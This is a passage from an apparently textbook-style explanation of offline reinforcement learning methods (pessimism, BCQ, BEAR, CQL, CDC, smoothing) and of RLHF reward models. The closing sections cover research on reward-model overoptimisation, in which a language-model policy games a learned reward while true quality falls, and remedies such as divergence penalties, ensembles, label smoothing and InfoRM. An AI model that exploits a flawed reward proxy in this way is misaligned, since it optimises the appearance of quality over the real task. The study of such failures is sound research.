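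Pessimism also aims to maximise the worst-case return, and Jiang and Xie point out that this can differ from minimising the worst-case loss. In the earlier pair of environments, a pessimistic agent always takes the known action, which has a reward of 0.5. Relative to the best action, it loses 0.5 in A, where the unseen action has a reward of 1, and nothing in B, where the unseen action has a reward of 0. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin loses 0.25 on average in either environment, which halves the worst-case loss, but its average return in B is only 0.25 instead of 0.5. A hospital would probably prefer the guaranteed return, while the coin might be the better choice for a company testing advertisements.

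### Good policies from wrong rewards

Pessimism can be so influential that the reward hardly matters. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard data sets with wrong ones, which were either all zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negatives of the true rewards. They trained about 16,000 agents with five batch methods. On Hopper, a pessimistic method called ATAC often did much better with the wrong rewards than the policy that collected the data, and sometimes better than it did with the true reward. The robot also stayed upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards was given for doing so.

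Their explanation combines pessimism with the way people record data. A Hopper run ends when the robot falls, so the data contain long stretches of hopping and nothing after a fall. A pessimistic method gives a very low value to whatever lies outside the data. For example, if rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the lowest possible value is −10. If every recorded step has a reward of −0.5 under the negated reward, hopping forever has a value of −5, while falling leads out of the data and has a value of about −10. The agent therefore keeps hopping, which also tends to move it forward.

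Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data in the long run a "survival instinct". It goes further than imitation, which can choose a recorded action at each step and still reach a place where the record stops. A method that plans ahead with penalties avoids such places. In a small grid with a key to reach and lava to avoid, the recorded runs were far from optimal, and those that touched the lava stopped early. PEVI reached the key with all three wrong rewards, while a policy that imitated the record failed.

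They prove that the effect occurs when the method is sufficiently pessimistic, the data cover everything an optimal policy would do, and the data have a positive bias. Positive bias means that every policy that stays within the data and does nearly as well as possible on the wrong reward also does well on the true one. Data from an optimal policy always have this bias, because following that policy is the only way to stay within them. Much poorer data can have it too if bad runs end early. The proof applies to MOPO and MOReL and to several model-free methods.

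The reward matters again when the conditions fail. In HalfCheetah, for example, every run lasts 1,000 steps however badly the robot moves, so the length of a run doesn't show how well it moved. With wrong rewards, the methods mostly did no better there than the recorded behaviour or an imitation of it, except on expert data, where they reached expert level. The methods also did worse with wrong rewards than with true ones on Hopper and Walker2d data from many different policies, because such data contain both good and bad ways of staying upright. Collecting more varied data can therefore make a method more dependent on a correct reward. The effect also varied between methods, with CQL failing almost completely on Walker2d when given wrong rewards.

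For the wrong-reward tests on Hopper and Walker2d, Li and colleagues deleted the transitions on which a run ended, and this affects how far the result carries over. If those transitions had remained, the data would have shown that a fall ends the run with no further reward. Under a negated reward, falling could then have looked better than continuing.

A high benchmark score can therefore come partly from staying within favourable data and only partly from using the reward. Li and colleagues recommend training each method with wrong rewards as a control. They also propose measuring the bias in a data set by dividing the best achievable return by the gap between that return and the worst return obtained with the three wrong rewards. If an expert scores 100 and the worst of the three scores 80, the bias is 100/20 = 5. If the worst scores 20, the bias is 100/80 = 1.25.

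The HalfCheetah scores above, except those on expert data, are therefore better evidence than the others that a method uses the reward. MOPO had the highest average on three of the four HalfCheetah data sets. PARS led on only one of four HalfCheetah data sets, but on five of the eight from Hopper and Walker2d. The margins are small, and neither study ran the control with wrong rewards, so we can't tell from these counts how much the survival instinct contributed.

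The same tendency can be useful for safety. Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe transition from the data for a set of benchmark tasks and trained two ordinary pessimistic methods on the rest. These methods performed comparably to the best specialised safety methods, except on tasks that involved moving in a circle, where their policies were often unsafe. A city could similarly remove cycles in which a queue blocked the junction, if the remaining record still contained a way to avoid such queues.

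The bias may also work against the designer's aims, and then even the correct reward may fail to produce good behaviour. A rush-hour record resembles HalfCheetah because it lasts the same half hour under good and bad control. A pessimistic controller trained on it with wrong rewards would probably do little more than reproduce the timetable. If a controller trained with the true reward clearly improved on the timetable, that would therefore be good evidence that it had learned from the reward.

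## Restraints on values and actions

A designer can also keep the recorded rewards unchanged and restrain another part of training, such as the actions the policy may choose, the critic's value estimates or the predictions of the next state.

### Choosing among actions like the recorded ones

BCQ, which Fujimoto and colleagues proposed in 2019 to reduce extrapolation error, searches for the highest value only among actions that resemble those in the batch. It trains a generative model, a network that produces actions the behaviour policy would probably have taken in a given state. In each state, the model generates several actions, a second network adjusts each one within a small range, and the agent takes the adjusted action with the highest estimated value. BCQ computes its targets in the same way, so a green time whose value is overestimated can affect them only if the model generates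 something close to it.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in deterministic environments with a finite number of states, a version of their method that uses a table of values does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the batch. The guarantee doesn't cover traffic, because traffic is random.

An agent that chooses from a short list of actions does not need the proposals. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) divide each action's estimated probability under the behaviour policy by that of the most common action, and keep only the actions whose ratio exceeds a threshold τ. Suppose a city used three green times with probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. The ratios are 1, 0.65 and about 0.017, so τ = 0.1 removes only the third. The method becomes ordinary Q-learning at τ = 0 and imitation at τ = 1.

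BCQ's rule depends on an action's share of the record, so it can discard an action that occurs many times. In a batch of 100,000 cycles, the third green time would appear about 1,000 times, which is enough to estimate its effect quite well, but BCQ would still discard it.

### BEAR and the cost of a narrow choice

Kumar and colleagues argue that a policy only has to stay within the data support, not match the recorded frequencies. If the behaviour policy picks among ten green times at random, a policy that matches its frequencies must also pick at random, even if the record clearly shows which one is best. Their method, BEAR, aims to allow any policy that takes only actions with at least some minimum probability under the behaviour policy, in any proportions.

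They prove a bound for an idealised version of the method. Let Π be the set of permitted policies. After many rounds of updating, the expected loss relative to the best policy is at most

γ/(1 − γ)² × C(Π) × δ + α(Π)/(1 − γ)

Here δ is the largest average error that an update adds under any permitted policy. C(Π) measures how far the permitted policies can take the agent from the recorded states. It is 1 if Π contains only the behaviour policy and can be infinite. α(Π) is the largest loss of value that the restriction can cause in a single update when the values are otherwise correct. It is zero if Π contains the best policy.

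At γ = 0.9, the bound is 90 × C(Π) × δ + 10 × α(Π). With δ = 0.1 and invented values for the other two quantities, it could look like this:

| Permitted policies | C(Π) | α(Π) | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the behaviour policy | 1 | 5 | 59 |
| Policies within the data support | 3 | 1 | 37 |
| All policies | 20 | 0 | 180 |

Kumar and colleagues found the same trade-off in the small grid described earlier. When they allowed only the behaviour policy, few errors spread from the poorly covered part, but the agent couldn't learn a good route. A medium-sized set of policies worked better. Designers can't use the bound to choose the set, though, because α(Π) depends on the optimal values, which nobody knows.

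The behaviour policy is usually unknown, so BEAR uses the maximum mean discrepancy to compare samples of recorded actions with samples from the new policy. With unlimited samples, this measure is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It is therefore an imperfect test of whether the new policy stays within the support of the data, and a tight limit on it can still push the policy somewhat towards matching the frequencies of the recorded actions.

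### Imitation terms

It is simpler to let the actor choose any action but charge it for departing from the record. TD3+BC trains the actor to maximise

Q(s,π(s)) − β(π(s) − a)²

where a is the recorded action and β the weight of the imitation term. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this as the minimalist approach, since it adds one easily computed term to an existing method.

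Suppose the recorded green lasted 30 seconds and the critic wrongly adds 1 to the value for every extra second. With β = 0.1, the actor chooses 35 seconds, where the penalty for another second equals the apparent gain. If the critic adds 10 per second, the actor chooses 80 seconds with the same β. The right β therefore depends on the size of the critic's errors.

Other imitation terms compare probabilities. Fakoor and colleagues derive the best policy for a standard penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy from the behaviour policy:

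π(a|s) ∝ b(a|s) × exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

where b is the behaviour policy, λ the weight of the penalty and ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose the record contains a normal green 99 per cent of the time and an extended green 1 per cent of the time, with values of −200 and −190. With λ = 10, the new policy uses the extended green 2.7 per cent of the time. With λ = 1, it does so 99.6 per cent of the time. So a good but rare action can win, unlike under BCQ's threshold, while an action the behaviour policy never took keeps a probability of zero.

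*BRAC+* (2021) proves that, under mild assumptions, value estimates can diverge even if training keeps the policy close to the behaviour policy. The one-state example of a runaway estimate makes this plausible. At γ = 0.99, a permitted action whose output is 1.02 times that of the recorded action gives a multiplier of 1.0098, which is above 1, so the estimate grows without limit. *BRAC+* adds a penalty on how steeply the critic's values change.

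### Lowering the values themselves

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, changes the critic instead. As *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes it, CQL lowers the values of unrecorded actions and raises those of recorded ones. In its simplest form, it adds to the critic's training error the average of

w(Q(s,â) − Q(s,a))

where â is an action from the current policy, a the recorded action and w the weight.

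CDC, the method of Fakoor and colleagues, draws several actions from the current policy and takes the highest-valued one as â. It then adds

η max(0, Q(s,â) − Q(s,a))²

with weight η. If the policy's action has a value of 12 and the recorded action 9, the excess is 3 and the CDC penalty is 3² = 9, before weighting. CQL's penalty is 3. If the values are 9 and 12 instead, CDC's penalty is zero, but CQL's is −3, so training can still reduce the total by pushing the two values further apart. CDC's pessimism stops once the policy's action no longer looks better than the recorded one.

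Both penalties lower the estimated value of the policy's action whether or not it is overrated, so they would lower it even if the true value were 12. CDC can even penalise a good recorded action when it compares that action with a poorer one recorded in the same state.

CDC also includes an imitation term, the log-probability that the policy gives to the recorded action. In 2021, Fakoor and colleagues compared the whole method with earlier ones on 32 D4RL tasks:

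| Method | Total score | Average per task |
|---|---|---|
| CDC | 1,397 | 43.7 |
| CQL | 1,245 | 38.9 |
| BCQ | 1,060 | 33.1 |
| Plain imitation | 984 | 30.8 |
| BEAR | 844 | 26.4 |
| SAC, an online method | 116 | 3.6 |

Without its two penalties, CDC scored only 174. Both penalties helped, but the penalty on values helped more than the imitation term. More than half of CDC's lead over CQL came from six maze tasks, and plain imitation outperformed CDC on some expert data, scoring 125.7 against 87.5 on Walker2d. BCQ's lead over BEAR conflicts with Kumar and colleagues' earlier finding that BEAR was more consistent.

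The value penalty also improved off-policy evaluation. Fakoor and colleagues added it to a method that estimates a policy's return by bootstrapping, then used the method to score 20 policies for each task. The average correlation between these scores and real returns rose from 0.01 to 0.37, and the number of tasks with a negative correlation fell from 15 to 4. A correlation of 0.37 is still too low to pick the best policy reliably.

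### When a restraint acts as a reward deduction

*Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes two places for a divergence term. Policy regularisation puts it only in the actor's objective. A value penalty also puts it in the critic's target:

r + γ(Q(s′,a′) − βD(s′))

where D(s′) is the divergence between the new policy and the behaviour policy in the next state. Replacing Q(s′,a′) with its own target, and repeating this for each later step, gives

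r₀ + γ(r₁ − βD₁) + γ²(r₂ − βD₂) + …

The critic thus learns from a reward of r − βD at every step except the first, and the actor subtracts the missing βD₀ when it chooses its action. Together they maximise the ordinary return for the reward r − βD, which is how *FOCAL* (2020) writes the objective. If the reward is −20 in every cycle and the deduction βD is always 2, the critic's value at γ = 0.9 is −218. The actor's deduction brings this to −220, the value of a reward of −22 in every cycle.

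Policy regularisation alone doesn't deduct later departures from the record when valuing an action. An actor may therefore choose a familiar action that leads to traffic where it must depart from the record. A value penalty lowers the value of that first action, as does a penalty on the reward in a learned model. But the divergence compares probabilities, so it doesn't shrink as the record of a rare action grows.

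CQL also has a reward equivalent in a simple case. Suppose that the values are in a table, and that training minimises half the squared error plus the CQL term with the current policy held fixed. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(s,a) = target − w(π(a|s)/b(a|s) − 1)

If the new policy uses an extended green half the time and the behaviour policy used it a tenth of the time, the deduction is 4w. The normal green gets a bonus of about 0.44w because the new policy uses it less often than the behaviour policy did. Averaged over the new policy's choices, the deduction is about 1.78w. For an action with b = 0, the formula has no finite result, and the value would fall without limit as long as the policy kept choosing that action. CDC has no equivalent fixed deduction because its penalty depends on the gap between two estimates.

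The value penalty has done little to improve results in practice. In Fakoor and colleagues' comparison, BRAC (the framework from the 2019 paper) scored 435 in total with a value penalty and 383 with policy regularisation, both far below plain imitation. Its successor, ReBRAC, weighted the actor's and critic's penalties separately, and removing the critic's penalty had only a small effect.

### A shorter horizon or a smoother model

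An agent that estimates transition probabilities from the batch and plans as if they were exact can also regularise the estimates. Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, show that several methods replace the estimated transition matrix T̂ with a weighted average:

(1 − ε)T̂ + εM

For a lower discount factor, M contains only zeros. Planning with 0.9 when the true factor is 0.99 corresponds to ε = (0.99 − 0.9)/0.99, or about 0.09, so the agent plans as if every step had a 9 per cent chance of ending the run.

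Smoothing with a uniform prior makes every next state equally likely in M. It works like adding imaginary observations to the record. In the earlier example, an extended green cleared the side street in both recorded uses. Adding one imaginary observation of each outcome changes the estimate from 2/2 to 3/4, which is closer to the true probability of one half.

Another method plans as if the agent takes a random action with probability ε, so M is the average of the transition matrices for all the actions. After planning, the agent follows the policy without the random actions.

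A lower discount factor and a uniform prior lead to the same optimal policy if ε is the same for every state and action. In the smoothed model, every action has the same chance of jumping to a random state. The jump adds the same amount to every action's value, so their ranking doesn't change.

The two methods differ when some state-action pairs have more records than others. A prior worth ten observations has a weight of 10/(10 + n) for a pair with n records, which is 0.5 for ten records and about 0.01 for 1,000. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 works like adding one imaginary observation to a pair with ten records and 100 to a pair with 1,000. Rathnam and colleagues consider this undesirable because the prior becomes stronger where it is least needed.

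The researchers tested the methods on small problems, using 15 or 25 short recorded runs in the main comparison. They expected a uniform prior to suit an environment where most states are connected, and a lower discount factor to suit a choice between a small reward nearby and a larger one further away. Planning with random actions should help near a cliff, where the penalty is 100 for a fall and 1 for any other step, because it makes the agent keep away from the edge.

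With randomly collected data, the results matched these predictions, though less clearly in the densely connected environment. As more of the recorded actions came from the optimal policy, a different method became best at the cliff, and none of the methods helped in the task with two rewards. The prior was expected to do better on uneven data, but it showed no clear advantage. A more accurate transition matrix did not always lead to a better policy, so a designer can't choose ε by the model's accuracy alone.

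A lower discount factor can also be written as a change in reward, since

r + 0.9V(s′) = r − 0.09V(s′) + 0.99V(s′)

where V(s′) is the value of the next state. If V(s′) is positive, this is a deduction. In the traffic examples V(s′) is −200, so it is a bonus of 18, and a state with even longer queues would get a larger one. A shorter horizon makes the agent less sensitive to errors in distant values, but it doesn't make it cautious about future congestion.

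### What each method needs and leaves uncorrected

| Method | What it needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ | A model of recorded actions and a limit on departures | It excludes good but rare actions |
| BEAR | Samples of recorded actions and a tolerance | It misjudges the support, or trusts bad estimates within it |
| Imitation term | Recorded actions and a weight | The critic's errors keep growing |
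| CQL | Actions from the current policy and a weight | It undervalues good unrecorded actions |
| CDC | Actions from the current policy and two weights | Recorded and unrecorded actions are overrated together |
| Lower discount factor | One number | It neglects important distant rewards |
| Smoothed transitions | Counts and a prior | The prior allows jumps that cannot happen |

None of these methods corrects a recorded reward that is too high by chance. For example, if the only two long green lights in the record come from quiet evenings, BCQ may allow long greens, an imitation term may encourage them, and CQL may raise their value. Smoothing the transitions does not change the reward estimate.

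### How the methods rank now

The 2021 scores are now mainly of historical interest. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods, not including BEAR or CDC, on 114 data sets, with up to about 200 hyperparameter settings per method and data set. No method was best everywhere. ACT, which imitates short sequences of actions and uses no value function, had the best overall result on tasks with continuous actions. On Atari games, where five methods were tested, imitating only the better recorded runs came first and plain imitation second.

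CQL came last on the continuous tasks but third on Atari. Omi and colleagues got similar results when they ran its original code, so a programming error is unlikely to explain its low rank. BCQ was best in mazes where the agent steers a point, but its typical score there was only 0.28, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the average recorded return. It came last on Atari. In 2019, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues found that BCQ beat every other batch method they tested on Atari. They used 10 million transitions per game from one partly trained agent, compared with 100,000 in the new study, so the two results need not conflict.

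IQL did best on simulated locomotion. Jackson and colleagues had also got better results from IQL and ReBRAC, and they left CQL out of their unified algorithm because they thought its performance did not justify its complexity. They then replaced ReBRAC's imitation term with IQL's, which gives more weight to recorded actions with higher estimated values. The new method beat ReBRAC at every number of test episodes on six of nine data sets, and IQL on seven.

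Imitation does much worse on OGBench, a newer benchmark that tests, among other things, whether a method can combine parts of different runs. In *ReBRAC-v2*, Tarasov and Katzschmann (2026) report average scores over ten groups of tasks of 2.8 for plain imitation, 23.4 for IQL, 31.0 for ReBRAC, 52.3 for the best earlier method and 74.8 for ReBRAC-v2. ReBRAC-v2 keeps the imitation terms in the actor's objective but drops the value penalty. Its critics classify values into 201 fixed levels, so their estimates can't exceed the highest level, however large the targets become.

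Performance depended heavily on the form of the imitation term. ReBRAC-v2 combines the log-probability of the recorded action with two measures of distance from it. Using only the log-probability cut the average score on six tasks from 63.7 to 7.4, and retuning its weight raised the score to only 18.7. The full method failed on one group of tasks, moving two cubes, where it scored 8.3 and the best competitor scored 40.1.

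Tarasov and Katzschmann used returns from the simulator both to compare about 600 designs on six tasks and then to tune two imitation weights. On the 40 tasks not used in either step, ReBRAC-v2 still led by 74.1 to 54.2, so selection on the test tasks doesn't explain its advantage. *Value-Guided Repulsion for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has since reported the best or joint best results on OGBench among the methods it compared, but it took its competitors' scores from other papers. Omi and colleagues warn against this practice unless the test conditions match.

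Rankings also depend on the choice of tasks and on tuning. When Omi and colleagues drew random groups of 10 to 15 continuous-action data sets, the top-ranked method differed from that of the full collection in about 20 to 25 per cent of the groups. Tuning moved IQL ahead of BCQ on the 49 data sets they used to check its effect. The discount factor affected BCQ more than any other setting on continuous tasks, so a comparison of restraints on actions can partly reflect differences in planning horizon.

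A designer who cannot run trials might start with settings that worked elsewhere. Omi and colleagues took the median of the best settings from other tasks and applied it to 25 new tasks. The typical score was 0.70, compared with 0.47 for a software library's default settings and 0.93 after full tuning on each task. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces TOReL, a procedure that tunes existing methods using only the batch. In tests with IQL and ReBRAC, it worked particularly well with ReBRAC.

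## Reward models learned from human comparisons

Nearly all the methods so far treat a recorded reward as a measurement, though sometimes a noisy one. Nobody can measure the quality of a language model's answer directly, so designers have to estimate the reward from data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision problem in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next word or part of a word. The next state is known exactly, because it is the old text plus the new piece, but the reward is missing. In traffic control, by contrast, sensors measure waiting times, but nobody knows how traffic will respond to an untried signal timing.

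In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model is trained to score highly on a reward model fitted to human comparisons. The language model can write any number of new answers during training, but the batch of human comparisons is fixed, so the reward model has to extrapolate when it scores an answer unlike any that people judged.

### From comparisons to rewards

The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, people prefer the first with probability

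exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If two answers have rewards of 1 and 0, people choose the first 73 per cent of the time. If the rewards are 3 and 0, they choose it 95 per cent of the time. These percentages depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same number to every reward does not change them.

Training fits the rewards by minimising a loss, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the answer people chose. The loss is 0.31 if that probability was 0.73, and 1.31 if it was 0.27. A model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to each answer in every pair has a loss of 0.69.

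Zhu and colleagues use an example with three slot-machine arms to show how this can go wrong. Arm 1 has a true reward of 1, and arms 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. People compare arms 1 and 2 a thousand times, but arms 1 and 3 only once.

Arm 1 should beat arm 2 in about 731 of 1,000 comparisons. The loss is then lowest when the fitted reward gap between them is log(731/269), or 1.00, which matches the true gap. Chance would typically move the fitted gap by about 0.07.

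Arms 1 and 3 are compared only once, so no result favours the loser. If arm 1 wins, the loss from this comparison is log(1 + exp(−g)), where g is the fitted gap r₁ − r₃. The loss is 0.31 for g = 1, 0.05 for g = 3 and 0.007 for g = 5. It keeps falling towards zero as g grows, so no finite gap minimises it, and the fitted gap grows without limit as training continues.

Arm 3 wins its comparison with arm 1 with probability 0.27. The fitted reward of arm 3 is then infinitely far above that of arm 1, and a policy that maximises the fitted reward earns a true reward of 0 instead of 1. This becomes more likely as the number of rarely compared arms grows. If people compare arm 1 once with each of ten arms with a true reward of 0, at least one of the ten wins about 96 per cent of the time.

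For any fixed mix of comparisons, the fitted rewards approach the true ones as the data grow. Zhu and colleagues therefore make the rare pair rarer in larger batches, so that it appears once on average in a batch of n comparisons. The chance that it appears exactly once is about 0.37, and multiplying by 0.27 gives about 0.10. They prove that for any n above 500, the held-out loss can be arbitrarily large with probability at least 0.09, and the policy loses the full reward of 1 with at least the same probability.

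### Overfitting without overoptimisation

The three arms show that a reward model can overfit without causing overoptimisation. Overfitting here means that the model's loss on held-out comparisons rises, while overoptimisation means that true reward falls as the policy optimises the model's reward.

Suppose training stops when the gap between arms 1 and 3 reaches 5. If arm 1 won the single comparison, the average loss on new comparisons of the pair is 1.35, compared with 0.58 under the true rewards. The loss is higher because arm 3 wins 27 per cent of new comparisons, while the model gives an arm 3 win a probability below 1 per cent. The reward model has overfitted badly, yet the policy chooses the right arm. If arm 3 won the single comparison, the loss is 3.66 and the policy chooses the wrong arm.

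A designer could easily miss the second case. In a held-out set with the same proportions as the training data, only one comparison in 1,001 involves arm 3, so the error raises the average loss by about 0.003. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes more generally that good predictions on the original answers don't guarantee good results on the answers an optimised policy produces. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments with language models, the true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps, even though they trained the policy on the version of the standard reward model with the lowest held-out loss.

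The true reward often rises before it falls. Suppose the starting policy π₀ picks arm 1 with probability 0.30, arm 2 with 0.69 and arm 3 with 0.01, and the fitted rewards r̂ are 1, 0 and 3. If training maximises the fitted reward minus 1/λ times the divergence from π₀, the best policy has the same form as under the Kullback–Leibler penalty in offline learning, with probabilities proportional to π₀ × exp(λ r̂). A larger λ therefore means harder pursuit of the reward model. The results are:

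| λ | Divergence from the starting policy | Fitted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 4.04 | 2.84 | 0.07 |

At first the policy mostly shifts from arm 2 to arm 1, which raises the true reward. Later it comes to favour arm 3, and the true reward falls sharply while the fitted reward keeps rising.

### Measuring the decline

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they had a reward model with 6 billion parameters label 100,000 pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They could then compare a policy's score on a small model with its true score, given by the large one.

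They used two ways of pursuing the small model. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n selection, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With d for the square root of the divergence from the starting policy, the true score followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the reward model. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers, and is back to zero at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

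Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher true scores and a smaller decline. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the true score substantially, but training for four passes over the same comparisons instead of one did not change it.

Random noise alone doesn't explain the decline. If the fitted score equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, an extra point of fitted score brings half a point of true reward on average. The policy's true reward is then lower than its fitted score predicts, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have another form or that something else also contributes. The noise in the three-arm example has another form, since the error is much larger for the arm that people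 rarely compared.

Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's judgements as the true score, found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that with those methods the true score can start to fall before the first pass through the data ends. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar decline when the reward came from scoring rubrics. On medical questions unlike those in training, the true score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training score rose to 72 per cent. On science questions, the true score lost 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

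Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their theory, a policy's gain over the starting policy is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K the permitted divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The second limit comes from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The theory treats the rewards of different answers as independent, so nothing is known about an answer that nobody compared. The policy can do no better than pick the best of the compared answers that suit the prompt, and the expected maximum of m normally distributed rewards is at most σ√(2 log m) above their average.

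They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people. The reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and were fitted to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they recorded the highest true score for any n up to 8,192. For the smallest model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0 per cent, but it fitted the two larger models less well.

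Growth this slow makes extra comparisons a weak remedy. With p = 1, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the theoretical limit by only about 37 per cent. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the permitted divergence grow in proportion to log M, which roughly doubles over that range. Designers still need real tests, because they have to find the constant of proportionality and because Aouad and colleagues used the true score to locate each peak. Real reward models also generalise to answers that nobody compared, so the good fit doesn't confirm the theory's assumptions.

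### Staying close to the starting policy

The most common remedy is the divergence penalty, which restrains the policy as an imitation term does, with the starting language model as the behaviour policy. A heavier penalty corresponds to a smaller λ in the table above. A designer who knew the true rewards would choose a λ near 1, but the fitted rewards alone give no reason to prefer that value to 3.

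In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. It made the true score level off sooner but did not raise it at any given divergence. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Designers can also improve the reward model itself. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combines several reward models rather than using a larger one, partly because a larger one has to start from a larger pretrained language model. As with MOPO's ensemble, though, the models can all make the same error.

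### Softening the labels

Stopping after one pass through the comparisons, a common practice, provides some protection. Zhu and colleagues show that if all arms start with equal rewards, one full training step makes each arm's reward proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the bad case of the three-arm example, where arm 3 won its only comparison, arm 1 gets 461, arm 2 gets −462 and arm 3 gets 1, so the policy chooses arm 1. But the rule favours arms that people compared often. An arm with 550 wins in 1,000 comparisons gets 100, while one with 60 wins in 100 gets 20.

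Their own method, iterative data smoothing, allows longer training. After each pass, it replaces every label y, which starts at 1 or 0, with

(1 − β) × y + β × (the model's current probability for that choice)

Suppose β = 0.7, as in their language-model experiments, and the model still gives each response in a rarely compared pair an even chance of being preferred. Over three updates, the label falls from 1 to 0.65, then 0.55, then 0.51. The pressure to widen the gap between the two rewards disappears before the model has changed much. For a frequently compared pair, the model learns the right probability before the labels have changed much.

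This works only if the label step β lies between the speeds at which the model learns rare and common pairs. One bandit simulation used a step of 0.01 for the model and 0.001 for the labels. With these values in the three-arm example, the model's effective step would be about 0.01 for the pair of arms 1 and 2 and about 0.00001 for the pair of arms 1 and 3, so the label step would lie between them. Arm 1 would rise to about 0.5, arm 2 would fall to about −0.5, and arm 3 would stay near its starting value of 0, so the policy would choose arm 1 whichever arm had won the single comparison between arms 1 and 3.

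Even with smoothing, training must stop in time. The equations that Zhu and colleagues use to analyse smoothing have only one equilibrium, where the reward gap is zero and the label is one half, even for pairs that people compared thousands of times. Their guarantee for common pairs holds only while the labels have changed little.

They then trained language models on comparisons labelled by a 6-billion-parameter reward model. The standard method began to overfit after one or two passes, but with smoothing the held-out loss kept falling and the policy's true reward kept rising. After each pass, they also helped the method by returning to the saved version that did best on separate validation data.

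In the simulation, Zhu and colleagues also tried pessimism, subtracting a larger amount from the rewards of arms with fewer comparisons. This failed, probably because the fitted rewards had no upper limit, and subtracting a fixed amount does not help if an estimate can grow to infinity. The simulation used only one random seed, and they acknowledge that bias in the data may matter as well as noise.

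### Discarding irrelevant features

A reward model may learn that people prefer long answers because many of the good ones in its data were long. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to remove such accidental features with an information bottleneck. Their model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a short list of noisy numbers, the code, and computes the reward from the code alone. Training maximises

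log(probability of the recorded choice) − β × (information in the codes)

where the second term measures how far the codes' distributions depart from a standard normal distribution. A feature that doesn't help to predict people's choices costs something to keep, so training tends to drop it.

In an experiment with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a policy trained with InfoRM beat one trained with a standard reward model in 58.5 per cent of comparisons on helpfulness prompts and lost in 13.9 per cent, as judged by GPT-4. The two reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out helpfulness comparisons, at 73.7 per cent for InfoRM and 73.6 per cent for the standard model. On RewardBench, whose comparisons came from a different source, InfoRM scored 68.7 per cent and the standard model 64.9 per cent. The usual check on held-out comparisons would therefore not have shown most of the difference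 between them.

InfoRM did not solve the problem on harmlessness prompts, where the policy still got somewhat worse late in training. On these prompts with Qwen 2.5, it also lost to a standard reward model with a divergence penalty, by 37.8 per cent to 29.7 per cent.

Miao and colleagues therefore penalise answers with unusual codes. They measure how far a code lies from the average code of the starting model's answers, relative to the normal spread of those codes. For a code of one number with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 6 has a distance of 3. With the penalty, the Qwen policy won by 33.9 per cent to 27.1. On Llama 2, the version with the penalty beat the version without it by 39.2 per cent to 16.3 on harmlessness prompts, but only by 28.2 to 24.2 on helpfulness prompts.

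They claim that this penalty is equivalent to pessimism. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the code's numbers and that the true weights lie within a known region around the fitted ones. An answer's lowest plausible reward is then its fitted reward minus a multiple of its distance in the code. To measure the distance from the starting model's answers, they also assume that people compared independent answers from that model and that each of the code's numbers averages zero.

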